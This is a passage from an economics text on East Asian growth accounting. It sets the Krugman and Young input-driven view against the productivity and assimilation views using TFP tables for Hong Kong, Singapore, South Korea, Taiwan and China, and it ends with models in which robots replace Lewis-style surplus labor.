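**growth of output per worker = TFP growth ÷ labor share + (capital share ÷ labor share) × growth of the capital–output ratio**

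In the example above, the capital–output ratio stays at 3, so the last term is zero and the formula attributes all 3% to productivity, as in the correction Hulten described. In the first section's example, the country only saved more. Its investment rate doubled, the ratio rose from 4 to 8, and the formula attributes the whole gain in output to capital.

### Young's figures divided differently

The table applies both methods to Young's 1994 figures. His measure of labor adjusts for schooling, so better education counts as more labor. Taiwan appears twice because Young gave results with and without his correction for government employees.

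| 1966–90 (Hong Kong 1966–91), % a year | Growth of output per unit of labor | TFP growth | Productivity, including the capital it draws in | Rise in the capital–output ratio | Productivity's share, usual method | Productivity's share, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 4.1 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 56% | 90% |
| South Korea | 4.0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 40% | 60% |
| Taiwan, official output | 4.5 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 53% | 75% |
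| Taiwan, corrected output | 4.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 48% | 67% |
| Singapore | 2.8 | −0.3 | −0.6 | 3.4 | None | None |

South Korea's output grew 10.4% a year and its labor input grew 6.4%, a gap of 4.0 points. TFP growth of 1.6%, divided by the labor share of 0.68, accounts for 2.4 of those points. Capital grew 3.3 points a year faster than output, and multiplying that by 0.32/0.68 gives the other 1.6.

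Using the same data, productivity now explains most of the growth in three of the four economies, because growth is measured per unit of labor and the capital that productivity drew in is counted as part of its contribution. In South Korea, TFP accounts for 15% of growth in total output, 40% of growth in output per unit of labor, and 60% of the latter once that capital is included. The corresponding figures for Hong Kong are 32%, 56% and 90%. Singapore's result doesn't change because, on Young's figures, it had no productivity growth to draw in capital.

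Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare defend looking only at output per worker by arguing that neither side was trying to explain employment growth. That is reasonable in a dispute about capital and technology. But Lewis's model is largely about how factory employment grows, and Krugman's forecast relied partly on the fact that employment could not keep rising. Leaving out employment growth therefore omits much of what Lewis and Krugman wanted to explain.

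In a comment published with Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's paper, Charles Jones objected that the method biases the result toward productivity. Any economy in long-run balance has a constant capital–output ratio, so the method attributes all its growth to productivity. Jones preferred to ask what explains growth above a normal rate, which he set at 1% a year for convenience. South Korea's output per worker grew 4.9% a year, 3.9 points above normal. Productivity explains 1.5 of those points, and additional capital and schooling explain 2.4. In Hong Kong and Taiwan, productivity still explains most of the excess. So the conclusion that growth came mainly from productivity is fairly secure for Hong Kong and Taiwan but doubtful for South Korea.

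Growth accounting can also miss the role of investment when there is surplus labor. In the numerical example of Lewis's model, capital, employment and output in the capitalist sector all grow 10% a year. Output per worker and the capital–output ratio stay the same, so there is no growth in output per worker to explain, and the growth of total output appears to come entirely from labor. Yet the sector's growth rate depends on how much profit is reinvested. If capitalists saved all their profit instead of half, the sector would grow 20% a year. A constant capital–output ratio therefore does not prove that investment was only a response to growth caused by something else.

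### Did rising productivity bring in the capital?

If better technology attracts investment, capital per worker should grow fastest in countries where total factor productivity (TFP) grows fastest. In *Economic Growth in East Asia*, Collins and Bosworth tested this in 88 countries between 1960 and 1994. After allowing for differences in starting conditions and trade shocks, they found almost no relation between growth in capital per worker and growth in TFP. Capital grew unusually fast in the East Asian economies, but their TFP growth hardly stood out.

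A moderate form of the pattern appeared among rich countries before 1973 and then disappeared. Developing countries showed no such pattern until after 1973, when a modest relation emerged, mainly because investment slowed and productivity collapsed in countries outside East Asia.

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare found that productivity growth was lower where the capital–output ratio rose faster, with a correlation of −0.42. They were puzzled by this and suggested that public investment may create less useful capital than its cost implies. Their finding is the best evidence against crediting productivity for capital growth, but errors in the data could be hiding a real link. Overstated investment figures, like those Hsieh suspected in Singapore, make capital growth look faster and productivity growth look slower.

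It is also unclear whether investment rose before productivity did. According to Collins and Bosworth, capital deepening added 4.6 percentage points a year to Singapore's growth between 1960 and 1973, while TFP added 0.9. Between 1984 and 1994, capital deepening added 2.3 points and TFP 3.1. These figures suggest that investment came first, but Young, using different data, found that Singapore's TFP grew fastest in the late 1960s.

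Gregory Mankiw, who also commented on Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's paper, favored the accumulation view but called the question of cause the weak point in his own work. Countries that invest more are richer, but investment and wealth could each cause the other. Jones said that settling the matter would require something that changes the amount of capital without changing how efficiently people use it. He doubted that anyone would find it, because whatever encourages investment probably encourages efficiency too.

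Singapore's compulsory saving may be the closest to such a test in these four economies, because the law raised saving regardless of what was happening to technology. Young's comparison with Hong Kong suggests that the additional saving produced very little extra growth. But Singapore also changed industries quickly and subsidized favored firms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of saving.

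### Learning to use foreign technology

Richard Nelson and Howard Pack thought the usual accounts understated the role of technology, and they also explained the boom differently. In *The Asian Miracle and Modern Growth Theory* (1999), they divide theories of East Asian growth into two groups. Accumulation theories hold that development follows if a country makes the investments. Assimilation theories hold that the hard part was learning to use technology from richer countries, and that investment was the means of acquiring it. Nelson and Pack accept that capital was an important source of growth but consider its "productive assimilation" critical.

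Suppose two textile firms each buy looms for $1 million. One firm's managers learn to keep the looms running and to make cloth that foreigners will buy, and the firm earns $200,000 a year. The other firm's looms keep breaking down, and it earns $20,000. Each purchase adds $1 million to the national capital stock, but only the successful firm has a good reason to buy more looms. If most firms in a country are like the successful one, the growth accounts will show very rapid capital growth, but not that the investment continued because managers and workers had learned difficult skills.

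Nelson and Pack's main evidence is how much these economies changed between 1960 and 1996, both in the size of their firms and in the industries they specialized in. In an earlier version (1998), they list four matters on which the two kinds of theory disagree: what entrepreneurs do, what technology is, what educated workers contribute and how exports help. If technology is a set of instructions that anyone can follow, a firm needs only the money for the machines, but if firms have to work out much of it themselves, they also need managers willing to take risks and engineers able to solve unfamiliar problems.

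Which of these theories is right matters to other poor countries. If accumulation caused the growth, they have to consume less for decades to invest. Borrowing ideas costs much less, as Collins and Bosworth point out, but Nelson and Pack argue that learning to use them takes a lot of effort.

Defenders of accumulation can reply that high saving and schooling were choices that most poor countries did not make. Collins and Bosworth reject the idea that East Asians were thrifty by culture, because saving rates in Indonesia, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan started out low. Singapore forced its workers to save, and most of Thailand's increase in saving in the late 1980s came from the public sector. Across countries, smaller budget deficits went with faster capital growth. East Asian governments also concentrated their education spending on the lower grades while many people still couldn't read.

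This reply is convincing for Singapore but less so elsewhere. In most of the other countries, Collins and Bosworth could not trace the rise in saving to any particular policy. They describe a "virtuous circle" in which investment and growth fed on each other, so growth may have caused some of the saving. South Korea at first relied on capital from abroad rather than its own saving. This capital averaged 6% of its output in the 1960s and 1970s, and foreigners presumably sent it because they expected Korean firms to use it well. By Collins and Bosworth's measure, schooling contributed only 0.6 of the 4.2 percentage points of annual growth in output per worker in East Asia, compared with 0.4 points in Latin America.

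One of Collins and Bosworth's results counts against a common version of the assimilation view, which holds that open trade brought in foreign know-how. Countries with more open economies grew faster, but only because they accumulated capital faster. Openness had no detectable effect on TFP. Collins and Bosworth warned against reading too much into this, because the index of openness depended heavily on black-market exchange rates, which reflect a country's general economic condition as well as its trade policy.

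### What separates fast growers from slow ones?

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare applied their method to 98 countries between 1960 and 1985. When a country's output per worker grew one percentage point faster than average, productivity typically accounted for 0.85 to 0.91 points of the difference. The capital–output ratio accounted for 0.03 points, and schooling and work experience accounted for the rest.

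William Easterly and Ross Levine also concluded, in a 2001 study, that productivity explains most of the differences in growth between countries. They added that investment is a poor explanation for booms and slumps, because a country's investment rate changes much less from decade to decade than its growth does. Park and Lau (2015) place the 2001 study among those that treat advanced foreign technology as the main driver of Asian growth.

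Collins and Bosworth reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Output per worker grew 2.7 percentage points a year faster in East Asia than in Latin America, and they attributed 1.6 points of that gap to capital, 0.2 to schooling and only 0.9 to TFP. Much of the disagreement is about whether the investment that productivity growth leads to should count toward capital or productivity. With their capital share of 0.35, counting it toward productivity raises productivity's contribution to the gap from 0.9 to 1.4 points, or about half.

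The choice of countries probably explains some of the remaining difference. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare gave Gambia as much weight as Japan, while Collins and Bosworth weighted countries by the size of their economies. Productivity fell year after year in several small, slow-growing countries, so counting each of them fully makes productivity look more important.

Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare also found that productivity accounts for less of the average country's growth than of the differences in growth between countries. Output per worker grew 2.2% a year in the average country, and rising capital–output ratios and better schooling account for 1.2 points of that. Accumulation can therefore account for more than half of the average country's growth and still explain little about why some countries grew much faster than others.

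### Countries that invested heavily and grew slowly

Accumulation alone does not explain why East Asia grew faster than Latin America, because the two regions invested similar shares of their output. From 1960 to 1994, according to Collins and Bosworth, Latin America invested 21.4% and East Asia 21.1%, but output per worker grew 1.5% a year in Latin America and 4.2% in East Asia. Taiwan invested 20.0%, less than the Latin American average, and its output per worker grew 5.8% a year.

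The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because machines and buildings were relatively expensive in Latin America. At international prices, Latin America invested 16.9% of its output, compared with 18.6% in East Asia and 21.9% in Taiwan. The same investment share also makes the capital stock grow faster in a country that starts with little capital relative to its output. In 1970, South Korea and Taiwan had capital worth only 1.2 times their annual output. If 4% of capital wears out each year, investing 21% of output makes the capital stock grow 13.5% a year at that ratio, but less than 5% a year when capital is worth 2.4 times output.

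The Philippines and Thailand are a closer match. Between 1973 and 1984, capital deepening contributed 2.0 percentage points a year to growth in both countries, and schooling contributed 0.6 in the Philippines and 0.5 in Thailand. Yet output per worker grew 1.2% a year in the Philippines and 3.6% in Thailand. In the following decade, capital's contribution fell to 0.2 points in the Philippines and rose to 2.6 in Thailand. One would expect this if investment follows returns, although the Philippines also had a debt crisis and the fall of its dictator in those years.

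Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's published data for individual countries include more extreme cases. The growth of capital per worker is the growth of output per worker plus the growth of the capital–output ratio.

| 1960–85, % a year | Growth of capital per worker | Growth of output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| Iraq | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Hong Kong | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| Gambia | 5.7 | 1.4 |
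| Iran | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Zaire | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Thailand | 4.6 | 3.7 |

Capital per worker grew faster in Iraq than in Hong Kong, but output per worker hardly rose. Iraq and Iran could pay for investment with oil revenue even if their factories earned poor returns, so they come fairly close to the test Jones wanted. They were also at war with each other from 1980, which must explain part of the result. The capital estimates measure what governments and firms spent, whether or not the spending produced anything useful. By this measure, Zambia and Guyana in 1985 had about a third more capital per dollar of output than the United States, but their output per worker was 7% and 11% of the American level.

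Such failures were unusual among the countries that accumulated capital fastest. Capital per worker grew at least 6% a year in ten of the 98 countries, and output per worker grew at least 4.6% a year in all of them except Iraq. Among the other 88 countries, only Malta's output per worker grew that fast, and its capital per worker grew 3.6% a year.

This does not prove that heavy investment nearly always works, because investment comes out of output, and few countries can keep adding capital at 6% a year per worker for 25 years unless output is growing quickly too. Countries whose investments earned little would have dropped out of the group, much as the Philippines stopped adding capital quickly after 1984. Iraq is enough to reject the claim that capital alone produces fast growth. The claim that fast growth requires a great deal of capital holds up much better, since Malta is the only country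 in the sample that came close to doing without it.

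## Did growth slow when the inputs ran out?

Growth slowed in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan soon after Krugman forecast that it would. The slowdown alone is weak evidence for his explanation. If he was right, slower growth in labor and capital should account for most of the slowdown, and growth should have slowed most sharply in Singapore, where productivity had contributed least.

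The longest consistent growth accounts are in APO (2025), the databook of the Asian Productivity Organization, an intergovernmental body in Tokyo. The table averages them over the 25 years before 1995 and the 28 years after.

| | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth 1970–95, % a year | 7.4 | 8.0 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Output growth 1995–2023, % a year | 2.7 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
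| Slowdown, percentage points | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| Part from hours worked | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Part from schooling and other worker traits | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Part from capital | 2.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Part from TFP | 1.7 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 2.5 |

(The parts do not always add up exactly because of rounding.)

Labor and capital account for all of Singapore's slowdown, more than four-fifths of South Korea's, two-thirds of Hong Kong's and half of Taiwan's. That fits Krugman's argument well, except in Taiwan. But Singapore slowed the least of the four, and Taiwan, which had the fastest productivity growth, slowed the most.

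Singapore kept growing partly because it found more workers. Krugman was right that the employed share of its population could not double again, but Singapore also let in large numbers of foreign workers. Lewis had noted that capitalists short of labor would want such immigration. Between 2005 and 2010, additional hours of work contributed 2.4 percentage points a year to growth, almost as much as in the early 1970s. After 2015 they contributed 0.1 points, and output grew only 3.0% a year.

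Taiwan was never a good example of growth without productivity gains. APO estimates that its TFP grew 4.4% a year between 1970 and 1990, which is higher than even Hsieh's estimates. Part of the difference may be that APO, like the early studies of South Korea, includes farming and counts land as capital. APO's figures for the other three economies fall within the ranges given earlier.

Krugman also expected East Asia to go on outpacing the West for a decade or more, and it did. From 1995 to 2010 the four economies grew 3.6 to 6.1% a year, compared with 2.6% in the United States. The National Interest's *Is Asia's High Growth Era Over?*, written after a slump in Asian profits in 1996, was more optimistic. It forecast growth of 5 to 7% a year "for some time" in South Korea and Taiwan, and 6 to 9% in China and the larger Southeast Asian economies. South Korea and Taiwan grew about 5% a year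 until 2010 and about 3% afterwards. China grew at the top of its forecast range, and Southeast Asia fell well short.

### Did productivity take over?

Park and Lau (2015), in *Productivity Lessons for the Asian Region*, conclude that the four economies have moved from input-based to productivity-based growth. In 1994, Lau and another economist could not reject the hypothesis of no technical progress. The newer study adds data up to 2010 and lets the rate of technical progress change in 1985. Park and Lau estimate that technical progress accounted for an average of 42% of the four economies' growth in the 1980s and for more in later decades.

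The evidence for this shift is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Of the four estimated rates of progress after 1985, only Taiwan's is statistically different from zero. Park and Lau also used ordinary growth accounting and found that the contribution of TFP rose after 2000. But when they adjusted for schooling, that contribution was roughly stable across decades, except in the 1990s.

According to APO's figures, TFP's share of growth roughly doubled between 1970–2000 and 2000–23 in Hong Kong (to 51%) and Singapore (to 22%), but hardly changed in South Korea and Taiwan. TFP growth itself rose only in Singapore, from 0.8% to 1.0% a year. In Hong Kong, TFP's share rose because the contribution of inputs shrank even faster than TFP growth did.

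Growth based on inputs can also continue for a long time at a moderate pace. Output in the ten countries of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) grew 5.3% a year between 1970 and 2024, according to *ASEAN's Regional Growth Account* (Nomura, 2026). Capital contributed about 60% of this growth and TFP about 10%.

The most recent figures suggest that the slowdown in inputs is continuing. APO's *Productivity Measurement* (2026) covers 21 member economies, including these four but not China. Output per hour across the 21 grew by 2.9% a year in 2015–19 and 2.5% in 2019–24, while TFP growth stayed at 1.0%. Taiwan is a recent exception. Its output at the end of 2025 was 12.7% higher than a year earlier, and Haver Analytics attributes nearly all of the increase to net exports, with strong demand for the chips used in AI. One industry can therefore lift a small economy a long way, but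 one year is little evidence of the long-run growth rate.

### The crisis of 1997

In 1997 foreign lenders suddenly pulled their money out of Thailand, Indonesia, South Korea and several of their neighbors. Banks and firms there had taken short-term loans in dollars, so when the local currencies fell, their debts grew and many failed. Diminishing returns reduce growth gradually over decades, so they can't explain why South Korea's output fell about 5% in 1998 and then grew about 11% in 1999. The crisis still seemed to prove Krugman right, as Felipe and McCombie note, though he did not claim it as support.

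Growth accounts still count an idle factory as capital, so a collapse in demand like the one in the crisis shows up as a fall in TFP. Between 1995 and 2000, TFP fell 5.0% a year in Indonesia, 3.2% in Thailand and 1.6% in Hong Kong. It grew in all three over the next five years.

Taiwan provides a useful comparison because its output kept growing throughout the crisis.

| Output growth, % a year | 1990–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
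|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 8.4 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| Taiwan | 7.6 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

By 2000–05 both economies had lost about 3.5 percentage points of growth, although only South Korea had been through a financial collapse. The crisis therefore probably explains little of South Korea's long-run slowdown. It may explain more of Thailand's, where capital contributed 7.0 percentage points a year to growth in the early 1990s, 2.2 in the late 1990s and 1.0 in the early 2000s, so investment did not recover along with productivity.

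Studies that end soon after the crisis mix the two kinds of slowdown. In *Accounting for Growth*, Bosworth and Collins (2008) compared 1980–93 with 1993–2003 in seven East Asian economies other than China. Growth in output per worker fell from 4.6% to 2.5% a year. TFP accounted for about half of the drop, and some of that loss was temporary.

### China's growth accounts

China is the largest case of catch-up growth, but its statistics are harder to use. In *Gold into Base Metals* (2000; journal version 2003), Young accepted the government's basic data but not its adjustment for inflation. Chinese firms had to report their output both in current prices and in the prices of an earlier year, and many apparently entered the same number for both. If a firm sold the same goods for 100 yuan one year and 110 the next, the statistics could show 10% growth even though its output had not changed.

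Young replaced these reports with the government's own price indexes and went on step by step for the years 1978 to 1998:

- Output per person grew 7.8% a year on official figures and 6.1% with the other price indexes.
- A growing share of the population was working, so output per worker grew 5.2%.
- Outside farming, output per worker grew only 3.6%, because so many people had moved into that part of the economy.
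- Workers there were also becoming better educated and more experienced. After allowing for this, output per unit of labor grew 2.6%.
- TFP outside farming grew 1.4%.

Young called this TFP growth respectable but not outstanding. Capital outside farming had grown slightly more slowly than output, so he attributed the rise in living standards mainly to additional labor, including people who had left the farms. He also warned that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. With the official price figures, TFP growth would have been 3.0%. Using the most favorable data throughout would have given 5.6%, and the least favorable −0.4%.

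Bosworth and Collins, who included farming, found TFP growth of 3.6% a year from 1978 to 2004, about half the growth in output per worker. Farming explains part of the gap between this and Young's estimate, because Young suspected the reforms had raised efficiency mainly on the farms. TFP for the whole country also includes the gain from moving workers out of farming, which Bosworth and Collins put at 1.2 percentage points a year.

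### Leaving farms and leaving state firms

China had another reserve of poorly used workers in its state-owned firms, which employed 52% of nonfarm workers in 1978 and 13% in 2007. In *Accounting for China's Growth*, Brandt and Zhu (2010) used a model with three sectors (farms, state firms and other firms) to estimate how much slower output per worker would have grown if a single factor had not changed.

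| What did not change between 1978 and 2007 | Growth lost, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Workers stayed on the farms | 0.97 |
| The state's share of other jobs stayed at its 1978 level | 1.61 |
| Investment stayed at 21% of output instead of rising to 40% | 1.37 |
| TFP did not grow in non-state firms | 3.79 |

The four figures can't be added together, because each change affected the others. Productive private firms, for example, gave people a reason to leave the farms.

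The gain from leaving farms was modest because the firms that hired these workers had too little equipment for them. State firms still received more than half of investment outside farming in 2007, although their TFP had grown only 1.5% a year, compared with 4.6% in other firms. Brandt and Zhu estimate that the return on capital in non-state firms stayed above 50% from the early 1990s. If capital had gone where it earned most, China could have grown just as fast without raising the share of output it invested.

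Zheng Song, Kjetil Storesletten and Fabrizio Zilibotti described a similar process in a 2011 article, *Growing Like China*. In their model, private firms are more productive than state firms but can hardly borrow, so they expand by reinvesting their profits. They hire workers away from state firms, and as long as those workers last, wages stay low relative to productivity and the return on capital does not fall. The model is very close to Lewis's, with state firms in place of the subsistence sector.

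Using existing resources better raises output but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate. Hsieh and Klenow (2008), in *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India*, calculated that manufacturing TFP in China would rise 30 to 50% if labor and capital were distributed among factories as well as in the United States. Spread over twenty years, that gain would add between 1.3 and 2 percentage points a year to manufacturing TFP growth, and the extra growth would then end.

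### China since the boom

APO's accounts for China show growth somewhat below the official rate. In the table they are averaged over longer periods.

| Percentage points a year | 1980–90 | 1990–2000 | 2000–10 | 2010–23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Schooling and other worker traits | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Capital | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| TFP | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
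| Output growth | 7.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

Krugman thought 7% annual growth was more realistic for China than 10%. China grew 8.9% a year between 1995 and 2010, so he was too pessimistic about the only economy for which he gave numbers. But China has become more like the Singapore he described, with capital's contribution rising from less than half of growth in the 1980s to three-quarters after 2010.

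China's National Bureau of Statistics reported growth of 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025. The working-age population has been shrinking since about 2012 and the total population since 2022. The government began raising retirement ages in January 2025, which will slow but not stop the fall in the workforce.

South Korea's economy grew 3.7 percentage points a year faster between 1980 and 1990 than China's did between 2010 and 2023, though the two countries were at similar stages of catch-up. Output per hour rose from 12 to 20% of the American level in South Korea and from 10 to 21% in China. Labor accounts for about 3 of the 3.7 points, half from hours and half from schooling and other worker traits. Capital contributed about the same in both countries. The Chinese figures include the pandemic and the fall in the property market after 2021, so they may understate what China could do in a normal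 decade.

### How economists date a turning point

A country can still have surplus labor when its workforce is shrinking, because there may be people on farms or in casual work who would take a factory job at the going wage. Economists mainly use three kinds of evidence to find out when the surplus ran out.

The most direct evidence of when surplus labor ran out is the real wage of unskilled workers, which should be fairly flat before that point and rise steadily after it. Average wages are misleading because they also rise when workers become more skilled.

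Comparing wage growth with growth in the number of migrants helps to show whether labor is scarce. Labor is still plentiful if employers can hire 10% more migrants by paying 1% more, but scarce if wages rise 10% and the number of migrants hardly grows.

Economists can also compare what one more farm worker adds to output with what farm workers earn. Suppose output per farm worker is $1,000 a year, and statistical estimates suggest that 1% more workers would raise the harvest by 0.35%. One more worker then adds $350. If farm workers earn $600, they earn more than they add, which indicates surplus labor, as on Lewis's family farm. Suppose people then leave farming and methods improve until output per worker reaches $2,000. One more worker now adds $700. If farm earnings are still $600, employers will start to compete for farm workers, and the turning point has passed.

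These methods can give very different dates. John Fei and Gustav Ranis placed Japan's turning point around the end of the First World War. Ryoshin Minami compared farm wages with the output of an extra worker and placed it around 1960. For South Korea, Fei and Ranis proposed the mid-1960s, and Moo-ki Bai proposed about 1975. The table lists the proposed dates and growth in the years after the later date, or after the earlier one for China.

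| | Proposed turning point | Growth afterwards, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | About 1918, or about 1960 | 8.9 (1963–73) |
| Taiwan | Mid to late 1960s | 10.5 (1970–80) |
| South Korea | Mid-1960s, or about 1975 | 9.0 (1975–90) |
| China | About 2004, or 2020–25 | 11.0 (2005–10) |

If the dates are even roughly right, surplus labor may have helped start these booms, but fast growth continued after it ran out. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan kept growing at around 9 or 10% a year for at least a decade while wages rose. Young's figures also imply that pay rose in South Korea.

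### Why studies of China disagree

The argument that China reached its turning point early rests on wages. Factories in the southern coastal provinces began to report shortages of migrant workers in 2004, and the economist Cai Fang argued that the turning point had arrived. Xiaobo Zhang, Jin Yang and Shenglin Wang found supporting evidence in Gansu, a poor inland province, where the real wages of casual workers had risen quickly since 2003, even in the slack season. Rising slack-season wages are a demanding test of whether surplus labor has run out, and the villages in Odisha would not have met it.

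Other economists thought plenty of surplus labor remained. Jane Golley and Xin Meng argued in 2011 that the wages of unskilled migrants showed little sign of a general shortage, and that many people in the countryside were still underemployed. Mitali Das and Papa N'Diaye of the International Monetary Fund projected in 2013 that the surplus would run out between 2020 and 2025.

Much of the disagreement over when China reached its turning point comes from the household registration system, which limits migrants' access to schools, health care and pensions in the cities where they work. Young people moved to the cities anyway, but many returned to their villages when they had children or grew older. Factories could therefore run short of workers while villages still had workers to spare. Economists who study factory wages date the turning point earlier than those who count underemployed villagers.

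Wages can also rise for reasons other than labor scarcity. China abolished its main farm tax in 2006 and increased support for farmers. In Lewis's model, these changes would raise factory wages even if plenty of surplus labor remained.

Figures since then support the later date. Official surveys counted 242 million rural migrant workers in 2010, 5.4% more than the year before. In 2024 they counted about 300 million, only 0.7% more than in 2023, and the migrants' average age had risen from under 36 to 43. But farming still employed about 23% of workers in 2023 and produced only about 7% of output. The share of workers in farming fell 1.3 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2010 and 1.1 points a year between 2010 and 2023, so the movement out of farming has slowed but not stopped. Many of the remaining farm workers are probably too old to become factory workers.

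### Labor, returns on capital or the frontier?

An economy with fewer new workers needs fewer new machines, so capital growth in Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea would have fallen even if returns to capital had not. The usual growth accounts count this fall under capital, and by that measure capital is the largest cause of the slowdown. Klenow and Rodríguez-Clare's method credits productivity with the capital it draws in, and doing the same for labor can separate out the part of the capital slowdown that came from having fewer new workers. The remaining capital effect is the growth lost because capital no longer outpaces output by as much as before, which is the effect Krugman describes in his argument about investment.

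The table applies this to APO's figures, assuming that labor receives 60% of income everywhere. China's column compares 2000–10 with 2010–23.

| Slowdown, percentage points a year | Hong Kong | Singapore | South Korea | Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor, with the capital it needs | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Productivity, with the capital it draws in | 2.8 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
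| Smaller rise in the capital–output ratio | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Total | 4.8 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

Labor accounts for the largest part of the slowdown in Singapore, South Korea and China. This includes slower growth in both schooling and hours. The end of the move out of farming also belongs under labor, although national accounts count it as productivity. If the gain from that move suggested by Young's figures had disappeared completely after 1995, its loss could explain most of the productivity row for South Korea, but only about a quarter for Taiwan.

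Assuming a labor share of 60%, falling returns on capital account for less than one point of the slowdown in every economy. With a share of 70%, the figure rises to about 1.5 points in South Korea and 1.3 in Singapore. Both estimates also assume that capital responds to labor and productivity, which is disputed, as the previous section explained. Someone who thinks investment came first would attribute more of the slowdown to capital.

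The remaining explanation is that a country nearing the technological frontier has fewer foreign methods left to copy. In 2023 output per hour was 94% of the American level in Singapore, 68% in Taiwan, 65% in Hong Kong and 50% in South Korea. Taiwan's large loss of productivity growth fits this explanation, since its output per hour had been 11% of the American level in 1970. Its exporters may have reached the frontier well before the rest of the economy. Park and Lau report that by the late 1990s the four economies were receiving about as many American patents per person as the rich countries.

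Distance from the frontier can't be the whole explanation, though, because fast productivity growth can evidently end while an economy still has much foreign technology left to adopt. Taiwan's output per hour was 32% of the American level in 1990, and its TFP grew 3.3% a year over the next five years. South Korea's output per hour was a similar 31% in 2000, but its TFP grew 0.6% a year over the next five. Japan's output per hour was 58% of the American level in 1990 and has since fallen to 51%.

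Closeness to the frontier explains least in China, where output per hour is still only 21% of the American level. The near-zero figure for China in the third row means that capital was still outgrowing output by as much as before. If capital had only kept pace with output after 2010, labor and productivity gains would have supported growth of about 2.5% a year instead of 5.8%. China may therefore still face most of the slowdown that Krugman's argument about investment implies.

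## Can robots play the part of surplus labor?

Growth in Singapore, South Korea and China slowed largely because labor could no longer grow as fast. Robots that could do any job a person does would remove this limit, because factories could build more of them. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects such robots to follow once AI can do all human cognitive work, and argues that a fully automated economy would grow many times faster than today's.

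Much of Lewis's model would still apply. A firm that can keep buying robots at the same price is in the same position as an employer who can keep hiring workers at the same wage. The return on capital need not fall, and owners who reinvest their profit can expand again.

A robot's equivalent of a wage is what a firm pays to own and run it. Binder uses the example of a $30,000 robot. If investors want a 10% return and the robot loses 20% of its value each year, it has to earn $9,000 a year. Over 8,000 hours of work, that is about $1.10 an hour before power, repairs and the computing that controls it. A human worker in Binder's example costs $30 an hour, so the robot pays for itself in six weeks. Both calculations assume that the robot works around the clock and as fast as a person.

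| | Surplus workers | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more | The going wage, which depends on earnings outside the capitalist sector | Interest, wear, power and repairs |
| Investment needed | Equipment for the worker | Equipment, and the robot itself |
| Who receives the pay | The worker, who spends it | The owner, who can reinvest it |
| Number at the start | A large reserve | Few |
| Limit on the number | The population | None from population |

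Lewis's surplus workers already exist, but an owner has to buy each robot before it can work. In the earlier example of Lewis's model, a worker with £650 of equipment produces £260 a year and earns £130, so the owner makes 20% on the equipment. Suppose a robot does the same work, and its wear, power and repairs cost 15% of its price each year. If the robot costs £300, the owner spends £950 on the robot and equipment and keeps £215 a year, a return of 23%. At £600, the return is only 14%. The robot gives the owner a higher return than the worker if it costs less than about £370, or just under three years' wages.

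The reserve of workers in that example ran out after 26 years. With robots, the turning point need never come.

### Growth when labor can be manufactured

Hanson (2001), in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, changed a standard growth model by making labor the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, survey the research that followed and give a simple model based partly on Hanson's. With slightly different symbols, it is

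Y = A × E^α × (L + R)^(1−α)

where E is equipment, L is the number of people and R the number of robots. Each robot costs p and does one person's work. Total capital, K, is the equipment plus the money spent on robots.

Owners divide their money so that the last dollar earns the same whether it buys equipment or a robot. They buy no robots while equipment is scarce, and start when

equipment per worker = p × α/(1−α)

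From then on they add robots and equipment in fixed proportion, so diminishing returns no longer set in. Output becomes

Y = B × (K + pL), where B = A × α^α × (1−α)^(1−α) / p^(1−α)

Each person now adds as much to output as p dollars of capital, the price of a replacement robot. As robots multiply, the people make less and less difference to the total, and output is nearly proportional to capital. If the country invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, growth approaches

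**growth rate = s × B − δ**

Nothing on the right side falls as capital grows.

The country in the first section's example starts with $40,000 of capital and $10,000 of output per person, has a capital share of one-half, loses 5% of its capital to wear each year and invests 40% of its output. Without robots, output per person stops growing at $20,000. If a robot costs $10,000, B is 0.25, and growth approaches 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.05, or 5% a year.

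| Year | Output per person, no robots | Growth | Output per person, $10,000 robots | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 2.5% | $12,500 | 6.0% |
| 10 | $12,200 | 1.6% | $22,200 | 5.6% |
| 20 | $13,900 | 1.1% | $38,300 | 5.3% |
| 40 | $16,300 | 0.6% | $108,300 | 5.1% |

(Output starts higher with robots because the formula lets owners exchange some of their old equipment for robots at once. In practice they would have to build the robots first.)

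In the example, robots sustain growth indefinitely only if each costs less than $40,000. At $90,000, owners would buy none for about 28 years, and output would then level off at $22,500 instead of $20,000. Trammell and Korinek point out that even expensive robots can become worth buying without a fall in their price, because technical progress raises wages. The same progress raises B, so a country with expensive robots could eventually pass the threshold for lasting growth too.

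### Wages and saving

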